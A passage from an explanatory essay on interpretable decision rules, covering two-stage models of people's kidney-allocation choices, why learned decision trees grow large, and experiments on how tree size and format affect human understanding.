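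Keswani and colleagues conclude that the usual readable models do not fit this kind of thinking. If a linear model gives a patient one point for a first child, it must give another for the second, so it cannot represent the participant who saw no difference between one child and two. It also cannot represent someone who cares about waiting time only when the patients are otherwise similar. Some linear models use only the difference between two patients, so they treat one child versus none the same as three versus two.

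Rules with thresholds and conditions avoid some of these problems, but the researchers think that covering every situation might take too many rules to manage. They also think each person's rules would need different thresholds and ways of treating a feature, which existing designs do not provide. They add that a readable rule need not resemble anyone's reasoning. They suggest combining the two approaches, using rules to treat individual features and a sum to combine the results.

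### Edit the features, then compare the patients

Several of the same researchers built such a model. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, divide a choice between two patients into two stages. In the first, the model *edits* each feature by turning it into a number of points, for example by applying a threshold or ignoring the feature altogether. In the second, it adds up the points and compares the patients. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the values of feature $i$ for patients A and B, and $h_i$ is the editing rule for that feature, the chance of choosing A is

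$$P(\text{A}) = \sigma\!\left(\sum_i \big[h_i(a_i) - h_i(b_i)\big]\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns a tie into a 50% chance and a large lead into near certainty.

Suppose someone choosing between two patients gives a patient one point for having any dependents, one for every ten years of life gained, and one for having waited more than six years. Patient A has two children, who together count for one point, would gain ten years of life and has waited three years, which makes two points in total. Patient B has one child, would gain twenty years and has waited seven, which makes four. B leads by two points, so the model gives an 88% chance that this person chooses B.

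How a person edits one feature can also depend on another. If this person counts years gained only for patients without dependents, neither patient gets points for them. B's lead shrinks to one point, and the chance of choosing B falls to 73%.

The researchers derive this form from a few assumptions about consistent choice. The order in which the patients appear must not affect the choice. A person's choices between A and B, and between B and C, must determine the choice between A and C. The effect of changing two features must follow from the effects of changing each one, except where another feature sets the context.

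They tested the model on data from two earlier studies, in which 15 and 40 people had judged dozens of pairs of patients a day for up to ten days. Each person got a separate model, trained on 70% of their answers and tested on the rest. These are the average accuracies:

| Model | 15 participants | 40 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% |
| Logistic model (a weighted sum) | 90% | 89% |
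| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% |

Two readable models did at least as well as the opaque neural network, which had only a few hundred answers per person to learn from. In Agrawal's study, a neural network needed more than 100,000 choices to overtake the simple models. Decision trees did worst, perhaps because a tally of points is awkward to express as a tree.

The new model's lead over the logistic model is at most one percentage point, much less than the variation between participants, so the case for it rests mainly on its rules. In the rules learned for one person in the smaller study, having any dependents mattered far more than having two instead of one, past crimes hardly mattered, and extra years of life counted only if a patient had no dependents. The model was 78% accurate for this person, compared with 76% for the logistic model and 70% for the tree. The logistic model did not capture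 the threshold at one dependent or the interaction between dependents and years of life. The tree captured both but did not show that crimes hardly mattered.

Nobody knows whether this person reasoned that way, since a different process might have led to the same choices. The researchers could check the method only on simulated decision makers whose rules they had written. It recovered one simulated decision maker's thresholds quite well. The researchers did not ask participants whether they recognised their own rules, and say that studies with users are still needed.

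### Rules that describe and rules that warrant

Suppose a hospital has a model that matches someone's choices about who should get a kidney 90% of the time, and the model picks patient B. The hospital now has good evidence that this person would choose B. To conclude that B should have the kidney, the hospital must also assume either that this person's judgments are likely to be right or that this person is entitled to decide.

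Sometimes the second premise is true. If the man who refused the antibiotic loses consciousness, a rule that accurately describes his past choices about treatment could help justify respecting his wishes, because the decision was his to make. But a member of the public who answered a survey has no such authority over two strangers who need a kidney. A community might have that authority if it adopted an allocation rule by a fair procedure. The rule's authority would then come from the procedure, and its fit to survey answers would matter only as evidence of what people might agree to.

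The Andersons rely on the first premise, since they learn only from cases on which ethicists agree. Agreement among people who have thought carefully about a case is better evidence than a click on a website, but they can still be wrong. Anderson and colleagues note that they included respect for autonomy in their list of duties because medicine had recently moved away from paternalism. A program that learned from the accepted judgments of an earlier generation might have produced an equally short and readable principle that gave the patient's refusal very little weight.

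Unstable judgments cause a different problem. Keswani and colleagues took two of their patient pairs from an earlier study because many people had changed their answers when they saw those pairs again. If someone chooses patient A seven times out of ten, a fixed rule can match at most 70% of those answers, by always choosing A. This removes the wavering but does not show that A is the better choice. The three other answers might have been lapses of attention, or the person might have remembered something important. A model trained only on the answers treats both cases the same. Cousins and colleagues recognise a version of this problem. Because their assumptions describe an ideally consistent person, they ask whether such a model matches how people actually decide or an idealised version of it.

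A readable rule can help because people can disagree with it. The Andersons borrowed their method from Rawls, who proposed going back and forth between principles and particular cases, revising whichever seems less defensible. The person in the smaller kidney study could see that the learned rule ignores extra years of life whenever a patient has a child. They might defend this by arguing that a child's need for a parent comes first. Or they might be dismayed that they had passed over patients who stood to gain decades, and change the rule. The new rule would match fewer of their past answers, but they would have a better reason to accept it. Similarly, a designer who removes social status from a model of Moral Machine choices makes it somewhat less accurate but easier to defend to a homeless person.

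Even if the person endorses the rule, patients might still object to it. A parent might point out that it treats one child and five alike, and a childless patient might ask why she should wait longer because she has no children. A readable rule would also help the human overseers that most of the interviewees wanted. A doctor who is given only the name of the recommended patient can either agree or work through the case again herself. If she also sees the points for each feature, she can tell that B won because of a seventh year on the waiting list, and ask whether that should count when A may not live through the month.

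## Why do learned trees grow large, and how is their size measured?

A doctor can question a rule only if she can read all of it. The trees for the eight loan applicants have three questions each, but a tree learned from thousands of cases may have hundreds. Such a tree may be large because the practice it was learned from is complicated, but there are other possible causes.

### Nodes, leaves, depth and average path length

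A *node* is any point in a tree, whether a question or a leaf. Tree A has three questions and four leaves, so it has seven nodes. In a tree of yes-or-no questions, each new question replaces one leaf with two, so a tree with $L$ leaves has $L-1$ questions and $2L-1$ nodes. *On the Trade-off between the Number of Nodes and the Number of Trees* (Akutsu, Melkman and Takasu, 2023) defines a tree's size as its number of nodes, while *On (Simple) Decision Tree Rank* (2022) counts leaves. The two definitions give different numbers but rank trees of yes-or-no questions in the same order.

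*Depth* is the number of questions on the longest path, which is 3 in tree A. *Average path length* is the average number of questions a case goes through. In tree A, three applicants (A2, A3 and A4) get a decision after one question, three (R1, R2 and R3) after two, and two (A1 and R4) after three. That makes 15 questions for eight applicants, an average of 1.875.

Tree B, which begins with arrears, also has seven nodes and four leaves, but every path has two questions, so it is smaller than tree A by depth but larger by average path length. The average also depends on who applies. For the five applicants with listed addresses, the average path length is 2.4 questions in tree A and still 2 in tree B.

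Larger trees can differ much more. Imagine a checklist of ten requirements that refuses an applicant at the first one he fails, and compare it with a tree that has four questions on every path:

| Tree | Nodes | Leaves | Depth | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree A | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1.875 |
| Tree B | 7 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Checklist of ten requirements | 21 | 11 | 10 | About 2, if half the applicants fail each requirement |
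| Four questions on every path | 31 | 16 | 4 | 4 |

The checklist is the deepest of these trees, yet most people leave it after one or two questions.

The best measure depends on what someone wants to understand. *Regularized impurity reduction* (2022) links the number of nodes to how easily people can understand the whole tree, and depth to how few tests are needed to explain any one decision. A refused applicant has to follow only one path. An auditor looking for a fault like tree B's reward for arrears has to compare leaves on different branches, so the total number of leaves matters more to her. In *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations*, Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek (2024) limited their trees to a depth of four, which allows up to 16 leaves, partly because a tree of that depth fits on a sheet of A4.

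All these measures can make a tree look more complicated than it is in practice. *Generalization in decision trees and DNF* argues that size is not always a good measure of a tree's complexity. If a tree has a hundred leaves but 95% of applicants end up at three of them, a lender can describe nearly all its decisions in three sentences, though it would need the rest of the tree for the other 5%.

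### Fitting noise

A program built to fit every label will also fit the wrong ones. A1's approval is the only one of the eight past loan decisions that the blacklist by itself does not reproduce. Suppose that approval was a typing error and the lender had refused her. With the label corrected, the address question alone separates the approved applicants from the refused ones, and the tree has three nodes instead of seven. The typing error alone would account for the two extra questions in the larger tree, even though they look like a policy of making exceptions for people with a steady income and no arrears.

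Even when the labels are random and there is nothing to learn, a tree that fits every label grows in proportion to the number of examples. Suppose the only feature is the applicant's date of birth, no two applicants share one, and a coin toss decides each label. If 1,000 applicants are sorted by date of birth, each has an even chance of having a different label from the next, so the label changes about 500 times. Each leaf covers an unbroken stretch of dates, so the tree needs about 500 leaves. With 2,000 applicants it needs about 1,000.

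Most programs guard against this by pruning, which means cutting back branches that seem to fit only noise, but pruning doesn't always work. *The Effects of Training Set Size on Decision Tree Complexity* (1997) reports that in experiments with 19 datasets and five pruning methods, more training cases often produced proportionally larger trees with no significant gain in accuracy. On one dataset, accuracy stopped improving early, but under three of the five methods the tree kept growing almost linearly with the number of training cases.

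Wrong labels make trees grow even larger. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) found that trees had substantially fewer leaves after a program removed the cases whose labels looked wrong. Some of that reduction comes from having fewer cases. The paper cites an analysis of a similar method that attributed about 42% of the decrease in tree size to the smaller training set. In experiments with artificial data, *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024) found that when many labels were wrong, a standard program with no size limit grew significantly larger trees than two alternatives and was less accurate on new cases.

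In bail records, some of the noise would come from differences between judges. If a harsh judge and a lenient one see similar defendants, and the program's data doesn't include who the judge was, the program can account for their different decisions only by finding some difference between the defendants. It might then add a question about age or postcode that neither judge considered.

### Cutting numbers at many thresholds

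Trees usually handle a numerical feature by comparing it with a threshold, such as an income of £2,000 a month. This makes it hard to compare two features with each other. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose monthly income is higher than their outgoings, and records both in whole thousands from 1 to 10. A tree can express this rule as follows:

1. If income is 1, refuse, because outgoings cannot be lower.
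2. Otherwise, if outgoings are 1, approve.
3. Otherwise both are at least 2, so repeat the two questions with 2 in place of 1, and so on up to 9.
4. If both are 10, refuse.

This tree has 19 leaves, and no tree with such questions can have fewer. Each of the ten kinds of applicant whose income equals their outgoings needs its own leaf. If one leaf covered both an applicant with income and outgoings of 3 and another with income and outgoings of 5, it would also cover an applicant with an income of 5 and outgoings of 3, whom the lender should approve. For a similar reason, each of the nine kinds whose income is one step higher than their outgoings also needs its own leaf. If the lender recorded amounts in hundreds instead, with 100 possible values, the same policy would need a tree with 199 leaves.

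Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019) explain in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* that, on a chart with one feature along each axis, a tree can draw the boundary between decisions only with lines parallel to the axes. The lender's rule is a diagonal line, so the tree has to approximate it with a staircase.

Such a tree is easier to read than its depth suggests. The longest path has 18 questions, but they concern only two features, income and outgoings, so a clerk could reduce them to one range for each. *Penalized Split Criteria for Interpretable Trees* (2013) makes this point about any path that uses the same feature repeatedly. Some researchers therefore count the distinct features on a path, a measure that *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (2026) calls explanation size.

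Allowing more flexible questions about each feature can also make trees smaller. In *Literati* (2026), trees with such questions and 25 leaves matched the training accuracy of ordinary threshold trees with 35 leaves on one dataset. On another, 20 leaves matched 40. But each question is harder to read, so some of the complexity has moved from the tree into its questions.

### Repeating the same subtree

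Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a steady income, no arrears and a year at the same address, and also anyone who offers both a deposit and a guarantor. This policy has five conditions, but the smallest tree for it has eight questions and nine leaves. The first question is about the deposit. Applicants with a deposit are then asked about a guarantor, and those who have both get the loan. Everyone else has to pass the three questions about income, arrears and address. Some of these people have a deposit and others do not, so they are on different branches, and each branch needs its own copy of the three questions. *Exploring the Decision Forest* uses a rule of this form, "XYZ or AB", to study how the size of a tree relates to its errors.

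The copies may also differ, because the program builds each one only from the applicants who reach it. A few unusual cases could lead it to leave out the arrears question on one branch and keep it on the other. People without a deposit would then face a different policy from people with one, although nobody at the lender had decided this. *Optimizing Binary Decision Diagrams with MaxSAT for classification* (2022) calls the copying of subtrees *replication* and the drop in the number of cases on each branch *fragmentation*.

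Representing a sum as a single tree causes more copying. Tan, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums*, consider a score that gives one point if a first condition holds and another if a second and third both hold. With a separate tree for each part, the first tree needs one question and the second needs two. A single tree for the total needs at least five, because every leaf of the first tree needs a copy of the second tree. In general, when trees are combined this way, their numbers of leaves multiply. Tan and colleagues add that the leaves of such a deep tree contain few cases and that the program is more likely to split on irrelevant features. Copying therefore also makes it easier to fit noise.

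One remedy is to let branches rejoin, which turns the tree into a *decision diagram*. The lender's policy then needs only five questions, because both groups of applicants can go on to the same three. Florio, Martins and colleagues (2022) explain in *Optimal Decision Diagrams for Classification* that people have used these diagrams less than trees because they are hard to learn from data.

### When most of the factors decide

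Trees are especially poorly suited to weighing several considerations. Suppose a hospital must give a kidney to one of two patients, A and B, and compares them on an odd number $n$ of yes-or-no factors, such as whether A has waited longer or would gain more years of life. Each factor favours one patient, and the patient favoured by more factors gets the kidney. Some participants in the kidney interviews tallied points in a similar way.

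Assume that the tree has no idle questions, so no path repeats a question or continues after the result is certain. A patient wins on reaching $m = (n+1)/2$ factors. With five factors, $m$ is 3, and a path on which A wins can end in three ways:

- After three questions, all of which favour A. There is one such path.
- After four questions, with the last favouring A and one of the first three favouring B. There are three such paths.
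- After five questions, with the last favouring A and two of the first four favouring B. There are six such paths.

A therefore wins at ten leaves. B wins at another ten, so the tree has 20.

For any odd $n$, a path on which A wins ends with a factor in A's favour, after $m-1$ others for A and some number $j$ for B, where $j$ is between 0 and $m-1$. Write $\binom{a}{b}$ for the number of ways to choose $b$ things from $a$. The factors for B can fall in $\binom{m-1+j}{j}$ different places among the earlier answers. Adding up the possibilities and doubling the total to include B's wins gives

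$$2\sum_{j=0}^{m-1}\binom{m-1+j}{j} = 2\binom{n}{m} = \binom{n+1}{(n+1)/2}.$$

The sum equals $\binom{n}{m}$ because each path on which A wins, with all the remaining factors counted for B, gives a list of $n$ answers with exactly $m$ for A, and every such list comes from exactly one path. This count does not depend on the order of the questions, so reordering them cannot make the tree smaller.

| Factors | Leaves in the tree | Questions in the tree | Questions if branches can rejoin | Lines in a points score |
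|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 20 | 19 | 9 | 5 |
| 7 | 70 | 69 | 16 | 7 |
| 9 | 252 | 251 | 25 | 9 |

The diagram with rejoining branches is so much smaller because only the running tally matters. With nine factors, each patient can have zero to four before the result is certain, so there are 25 (5 × 5) possible tallies.

As a points score, the rule is to give each patient one point for each factor in their favour and choose the patient with more points. It can also be written as a table headed "at least five of these nine". *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* (2015) recommends such tables because the user doesn't have to work out a mathematical expression. A tree that can use "at least five of these nine" as a question, as TREPAN's trees can, needs one question and two leaves.

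A score is also easier to change. If the hospital decides that waiting time should count three times as much as any other factor, it changes one number. In the tree, the same change in policy would affect leaves on many branches, and someone would have to find them all.

Average path length barely reflects this problem. If each factor is equally likely to favour either patient, reaching a decision with the nine-factor tree takes about 7.5 questions on average and never more than nine. A patient could follow her own path fairly easily, but would probably not realise that the whole tree, with its 251 other paths, only counts how many factors favour each patient.

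### A limit on size can change the rule

If a hospital limits its tree to four questions on any path, the tree can't express the rule that a patient wins when at least five of nine factors favour them. It would ignore at least five factors in every decision. A patient favoured by all the ignored factors would win under the original rule but could lose under the tree.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, found signs of this effect in data on which of two chatbot answers people preferred. They had language models write principles that might explain the choices and judge which answer each principle favoured, then compared ways of combining these votes. A majority vote weights every applicable principle equally, while a priority rule uses only the applicable principle with the best record. For $d$ principles, a tree for the priority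 rule needs only $2d+1$ leaves, while Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree for the majority vote needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$. With nine principles, the priority tree needs 19 leaves and the majority tree needs exactly 252, far more than the proven minimum of 16.

With their improved principles, learned decision trees matched the priority rule's answer 95.5% of the time and the majority vote's 83.7% of the time. The majority vote matched people's choices slightly more often than the trees did (64.6% to 62.3%), though the margins of error overlap. Clifford and colleagues suggest that limits on size push trees towards priority rules. In kidney allocation, a hospital that had always weighed all the factors together would then let one or two settle most cases. The change would be moral as well as technical, though the hospital might think it had only made its policy easier to read.

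### Rules that suit a tree better

Points scores have the opposite weakness. In Bench-Capon's invented benefit, a claimant had to live near the hospital if the patient was an in-patient and far from it if the patient was an out-patient. A tree needs three questions for this condition, but no score that adds separate points for distance and type of patient can express it. The two kinds of claimant who qualify are near with an in-patient and far with an out-patient. Together they have one "near", one "far", one "in-patient" and one "out-patient", as do the two kinds who don't qualify. Both pairs therefore have the same total points, so no threshold can have both qualifying kinds above it and both of the others below it.

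A tree with 252 leaves may therefore represent a complicated policy, or a simple one that is hard to write as a tree. To test this, the hospital can fit a points score to the same cases. If the score matches new decisions as well as the tree does, the policy may be little more than a tally. The hospital can also correct doubtful labels and see whether the tree shrinks. If every form it tries is long even with reliable labels, the policy is probably complicated, and the hospital will have to explain why it draws so many distinctions between patients.

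## How does the size of a tree affect people's understanding of it?

After ID3 had solved its first chess problem, Quinlan gave it a harder one from the same endgame, king and rook against king and knight. ID3 had to recognise positions in which the side with the rook has a move that guarantees checkmate or the capture of the knight on its following turn. Chess masters can take half a minute over such a position and occasionally get it wrong. According to Michie, Quinlan worked out 49 features of a position and gave the program 715 examples. In 34 seconds it produced an accurate tree with 177 nodes and 84 tests. The tree ran five times as fast as the best program Quinlan could write by hand, which had taken him months.

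A chess master who looked at the tree could not understand any of it, and Michie called it "completely opaque". His Edinburgh laboratory had the same problem with other chess trees, as did industrial partners who used learned trees to find faults in circuit boards.

The master could probably have used the tree. A tree of yes-or-no questions can have 90 leaves with no path longer than seven questions, so classifying one position by hand need not take long. But he could not see what the questions, taken together, had to do with chess. Following one case to its decision, predicting what the tree would do with other cases, and judging whether the whole rule makes sense are three different tasks. One master's reaction to one tree is also not enough evidence that size was the problem, since a short rule can be baffling too. Later researchers ran controlled experiments, but most of these experiments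 tested only the first two tasks.

### Following one case

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, gave 1,000 online participants three models each: a decision tree, a weighted sum and a small neural network. The tree was a diagram, and the other two were worksheets with a blank for each step of the arithmetic. The features were just letters with numbers attached, so nobody could use outside knowledge. Participants first worked out the model's yes-or-no answer for one set of numbers. The researchers then changed one of the numbers and asked for the new answer. The percentages below are for the 930 people who passed a simple addition test and said that they had really tried:

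| Model | First answer correct | Answer after the change correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Weighted sum | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Someone guessing would get about half the answers right in each of the first two columns. People did best with trees, but nearly a quarter gave the wrong answer when they only had to follow the branches.

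Slack and colleagues measured size by counting the operations a computer performs to reach an answer. In a tree, each question takes three operations: looking up a value, checking whether this point is a leaf, and making the comparison. Reaching the leaf takes two more. In their example tree, one case takes five questions and 17 operations, while another takes ten questions and 32 operations. For trees, this measures the length of the path, regardless of how many other leaves the tree has. As the number of operations rose, participants took longer and made more mistakes. For the other two models, accuracy showed no clear trend, possibly because the researchers tried a narrower range of sizes.

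Rok Piltaver and colleagues came to a similar conclusion in *What Makes Classification Trees Comprehensible?* (2016). Their 69 participants answered a survey of 98 questions about trees that differed in layout, number of leaves, depth and number of branches at each split. The most important influence was question depth, their term for the depth of the deepest leaf a person has to reach to answer the question. For example, "Does the lender approve A2?" has a question depth of one in tree A, the first tree grown from the eight loan applications, because A2's unlisted address is enough to decide the application. The same question about A1 has a depth of three, so it takes more work to answer even though the tree is the same size.

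The length of the path is therefore the best guide to how hard it is to follow one case. A tree with 64 leaves can have six questions on every path, only two more than a tree with 16 leaves. An applicant checking his own refusal may hardly notice the difference, as long as he can find his way around the diagram.

Even short tasks of this kind reveal large differences between types of model. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) gave 15 people a tree, a list of rules and a neural network for balancing a pole on a moving cart, and asked them to work out what each would do in five situations. The researchers had simplified the network's weights to make the arithmetic less frustrating. Participants were still faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both as more usable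 and easier to interpret. When they saw the full network afterwards, they said they would have given up. The study did not vary the size of the trees, so it cannot show when a tree would lose this advantage.

### Predicting what would happen in another case

A refused applicant often wants to know what would have to change for the lender to approve him. The second task in Slack's experiment was an easy version of this problem, because participants were told which number had changed and only had to find the new answer. When using a tree, they did as well on this task as on the first and took much less time, which suggests that they did not work through the whole model again. An applicant who has to find the right change himself must explore branches that his own case never reached, as R3 would have to in tree A.

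Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, compared the effects of size with those of the question being asked. They used decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules, instead of trees. The rules described what imaginary aliens liked to eat or which medicines suited them. Participants had to make a recommendation that fitted the rules, check a recommendation, and say whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer. The researchers recruited 900 people for six experiments, but only 367 answered enough practice questions correctly and finished without long pauses.

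In the experiments on size, the lists had two, five or ten lines. Each additional line added about a second to the time people took to answer correctly, so going from two lines to ten added eight or nine seconds. The extra lines had no clear effect on accuracy. The type of question mattered more. Asking about a change instead of a recommendation added 14 seconds in one experiment and 21 in the other, and cut the odds of a correct answer by at least three quarters.

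This result does not show that people can use a list of any length without making mistakes. It leaves out participants who failed the practice questions, and they might have struggled most with long lists. The researchers also told participants to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty was likely to make them slower rather than less accurate. A list of ten lines is also short compared with a learned tree that has hundreds of leaves.

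A second pair of experiments varied the number of intermediate concepts. For example, a lender might define a "settled applicant" as someone with a steady income and a year at the same address. Each such concept slowed participants by about six seconds, as much as five or six extra lines did. Participants were also slower when the list defined the concepts on separate lines than when it repeated the conditions inside the rules, so dividing a large tree into named modules may not make it clearer. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite result, and suggest that the separate definitions may have made the list harder to scan.

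The format that best helps people predict what a decision rule will do depends partly on the reader. In *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022) asked 231 online participants to predict what a simulated car on a highway would do next. Participants watched four short clips and chose from five answers for each. They then repeated the task with an explanation of the rule the car was following. Some got a decision tree, and others got a prose description, a simplified and indented version of that description, or a short computer program.

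On average, people given the tree answered over one more question out of four correctly than people given either kind of text. But participants with little computing experience scored better on prediction with the simplified text than with the tree. So an institution that chose a format by its average results could make its rule harder to understand for the customers who most need help with it.

### Judging the whole rule

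A fault like tree B's reward for arrears shows up only when a reader compares leaves on different branches, so the number of leaves matters more for this task than the length of any path. The number of pairs that might contain such a fault grows especially fast. In the trees below, every path has the same number of questions and half the leaves approve:

| Leaves | Questions on each path | Pairs of one approving leaf and one refusing leaf |
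|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 16 | 4 | 64 |
| 64 | 6 | 1,024 |
| 256 | 8 | 16,384 |

Adding two questions to each path makes little difference to an applicant, but it gives an auditor sixteen times as many pairs of leaves to compare. She can dismiss many of them quickly, and a program can check them all once someone has specified which traits should never count against an applicant. But if she is reading the tree to find out what might be wrong with it, the number of leaves matters far more than the length of any path.

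There is less experimental evidence about this task. Johan Huysmans and colleagues tested something close to it in a 2011 study of credit scoring, *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models*. They gave business students decision tables, trees and two kinds of rules. The questions ranged from classifying an applicant to deciding whether two models were logically equivalent, which requires examining both in full. Students answered most accurately, quickly and confidently with the tables, and preferred them. Their answers were generally slower and less accurate with larger models. Understanding therefore depended on both a model's size and how its logic was presented.

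In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) compared explanations of one path through a decision tree with explanations of the whole tree. They built trees for heart-disease risk from Australian patient records and turned them into English. Some explanations gave only the conditions on one patient's path. Others listed every rule in the tree that led to a prediction of high risk, and showed which of them applied to the patient. Each kind had an easier version, from a tree with six leaves, and a harder version, from a tree with nine or ten.

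Participants then ticked the facts about the patient that they thought the system had used. The error in the table is the share of facts that they wrongly ticked or wrongly left out, averaged over the 49 people in the analysis. Participants also rated, from 0 to 1, how strongly they agreed that they understood how the model would behave for another patient.

| Explanation | Leaves in the tree | Error | Rated understanding |
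|---|---|---|---|
| One path, easier | 6 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| One path, harder | 9 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Whole tree, easier | 6 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| Whole tree, harder | 10 | 0.30 | 0.74 |

People made more errors about the whole tree than about one path, and more errors in the harder versions of both. When the tree had only three or four more leaves, the average error about the whole tree rose by more than half.

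Besides differing in size, the harder explanations contained conditions, introduced by "even if", that seemed to count against the conclusion. For example, an explanation might be that a patient is at high risk because he is overweight and drinks heavily, even if he is not a heavy smoker. About half or more of the participants left out the facts that followed "even if", and the researchers counted this as an error.

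Some of those participants may have understood the rule rather well. In the tree that Sivaprasad and colleagues use as an illustration, all heavy smokers are at high risk, so the patient's weight and drinking determine his prediction whether or not he smokes heavily. Someone who left out the smoking condition on his path would still have given a sufficient reason, the smallest set of facts that determines the decision. If the harder trees contained similar paths, part of the measured error for single patients comes from treating every question on a path as a reason. This defence does not work for the whole tree, because smoking affects the predictions for other patients.

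The best measure of a whole tree's difficulty is still uncertain. Schaaf and colleagues call average path length a good indicator of comprehensibility, and checked the comprehensibility of their own trees by looking at them. Lage, in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, used people's responses to guide the search for an interpretable model. The results suggested that different measures of simplicity suited different datasets. According to Slack and colleagues, the measures included the number of nodes and the average path length. A lender whose program minimises one of these measures may therefore get a tree that its staff do not find the clearest.

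### Feeling that one understands

Sivaprasad's participants rated their understanding highest for the explanation they made the most errors about. The differences between the ratings were too small to be reliable, but the errors differed clearly. So on average, people did not notice that the harder explanations left them with a less accurate understanding. When the researchers grouped the participants by their answers, 11 strongly preferred explanations of a single path, and 16 strongly preferred explanations of the whole tree. The other 22 had weaker preferences, but also rated the whole tree highest.

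Tambwekar and colleagues found a similar gap. Participants predicted the car's behaviour best with the tree, but rated the simplified text as more useful. They also viewed the system more favourably if an introductory video showed the car reaching the finish line rather than crashing, although the car followed the same rule in both videos. Likewise, an applicant's opinion of an explanation might depend on whether they were approved or refused.

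Some research on the understandability of models relies entirely on such opinions. In a 2011 survey by Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson, people rated trees as more understandable than sets of rules. Lage and colleagues cite the survey as evidence that larger models can sometimes be more interpretable. Asking people what they prefer is reasonable, since they may refuse to read a format they dislike. But a bank that surveyed its customers about a new tree would learn whether they felt informed, and might never discover that many had misunderstood the rule.

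### Small trees that tell people little

Alex Freitas argued in *Comprehensible Classification Models* (2014) that size alone is not a good measure of how comprehensible a tree is, because the number of nodes describes the tree's form but not what its questions mean to the reader. Experts may also distrust a model that seems too simple for the problem, and sometimes prefer a larger one that includes more of the factors they know to be relevant.

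A well-known public dataset describes 8,124 mushrooms from a field guide by 22 features and labels each one edible or poisonous. A tree with only one question, about smell, can classify most of them. It calls a mushroom edible if it smells of almonds or anise or has no smell, and poisonous otherwise. This rule is easy to follow and is right for 98.5% of the mushrooms.

But all 120 of the tree's mistakes are poisonous mushrooms with no smell. A reader learns from the tree to avoid mushrooms that smell bad, which most people would do anyway, but not how to recognise a poisonous one that doesn't smell. Adding a check for a green spore print would catch 72 of the 120. The larger tree takes longer to read, but a mushroom picker would learn much more from it.

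Small trees can also make a weak pattern look like a firm rule. Nemecek and colleagues grew a tree from data on defendants whom the COMPAS system had scored. One leaf predicts that people under 23 with up to three prior counts will reoffend within two years. A judge could easily remember this rule, but it was wrong for 40% of the new defendants it applied to. The diagram shows each leaf's accuracy beside its prediction, which helps, but people may remember the rule without its accuracy.

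Nemecek and colleagues respond by growing trees to make the least accurate leaf as accurate as possible. On another dataset, the least accurate leaf in their tree was 86.5% accurate on new cases, compared with 57.1% in a tree from a standard program with similar overall accuracy. Neither figure depends on how easy the tree is to read.

There is also evidence that showing people how a model works can make it harder for them to notice its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that added up either two or eight weighted features, and only some of them could see the weights. As one would expect, participants predicted the model's answers best when it had two features and they could see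 the weights.

The researchers also included unusual apartments for which the model's price was badly wrong, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the weights were less able to detect and correct these mistakes than those who saw only the price. The researchers think the participants who saw the weights had too much information to deal with. Someone busy checking the sum may not ask why an apartment with one bedroom has three bathrooms.

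This result counts against the argument that readable rules help people find faults, but it does not refute it, because the participants were looking for a bad answer about one apartment, not a bad rule. A doctor can object to the asthma rule before she applies it to anyone. But a clerk who processes applications with a printed tree beside her is in much the same position as the people pricing apartments. She may follow every branch correctly and be less likely to notice that an applicant is a special case.

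### The limit of five to nine conditions

Nemecek and colleagues cite the psychologist Jacob Feldman (2000) for the claim that the most complex logical rules people can understand have a complexity of five to nine, depending on the person's ability. Complexity here means the number of conditions, counting repeats, in the shortest equivalent formula that uses only "and", "or" and "not".

By this measure, the two trees for the eight loan applicants are not equally complex, although each has seven nodes. With $L$ for a listed address, $D$ for arrears and $S$ for steady income, the shortest formulas for approval are

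$$\text{tree A: } \neg L \lor (\neg D \land S), \qquad \text{tree B: } (D \land \neg L) \lor (\neg D \land S).$$

Tree A's formula contains three conditions, while tree B's contains four because it uses arrears twice, once in the applicant's favour and once against. The measure therefore reflects a difference that the number of nodes does not. However, both trees are well within the proposed limit, so checking tree B against it would not have flagged a problem.

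Feldman's experiments also differ from reading a tree because they measured how well people learned a category from examples. People found a category harder to learn when the shortest formula for it was longer. A loan applicant with a printed tree can read the rule and does not have to discover it.

The same range appears in George Miller's 1956 argument that people can hold about seven items in working memory. Lage and colleagues note that this argument suggests some limit on the length of explanations. But an item can contain a lot of information. The letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as the names of three American agencies than one by one. What counts as one item therefore depends on what the reader already knows. An experienced loan officer might treat "self-employed with irregular income" as a single idea, while a new customer has to consider each part separately. Both can also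 look back at the tree if it is in front of them, so neither has to hold all of it in memory.

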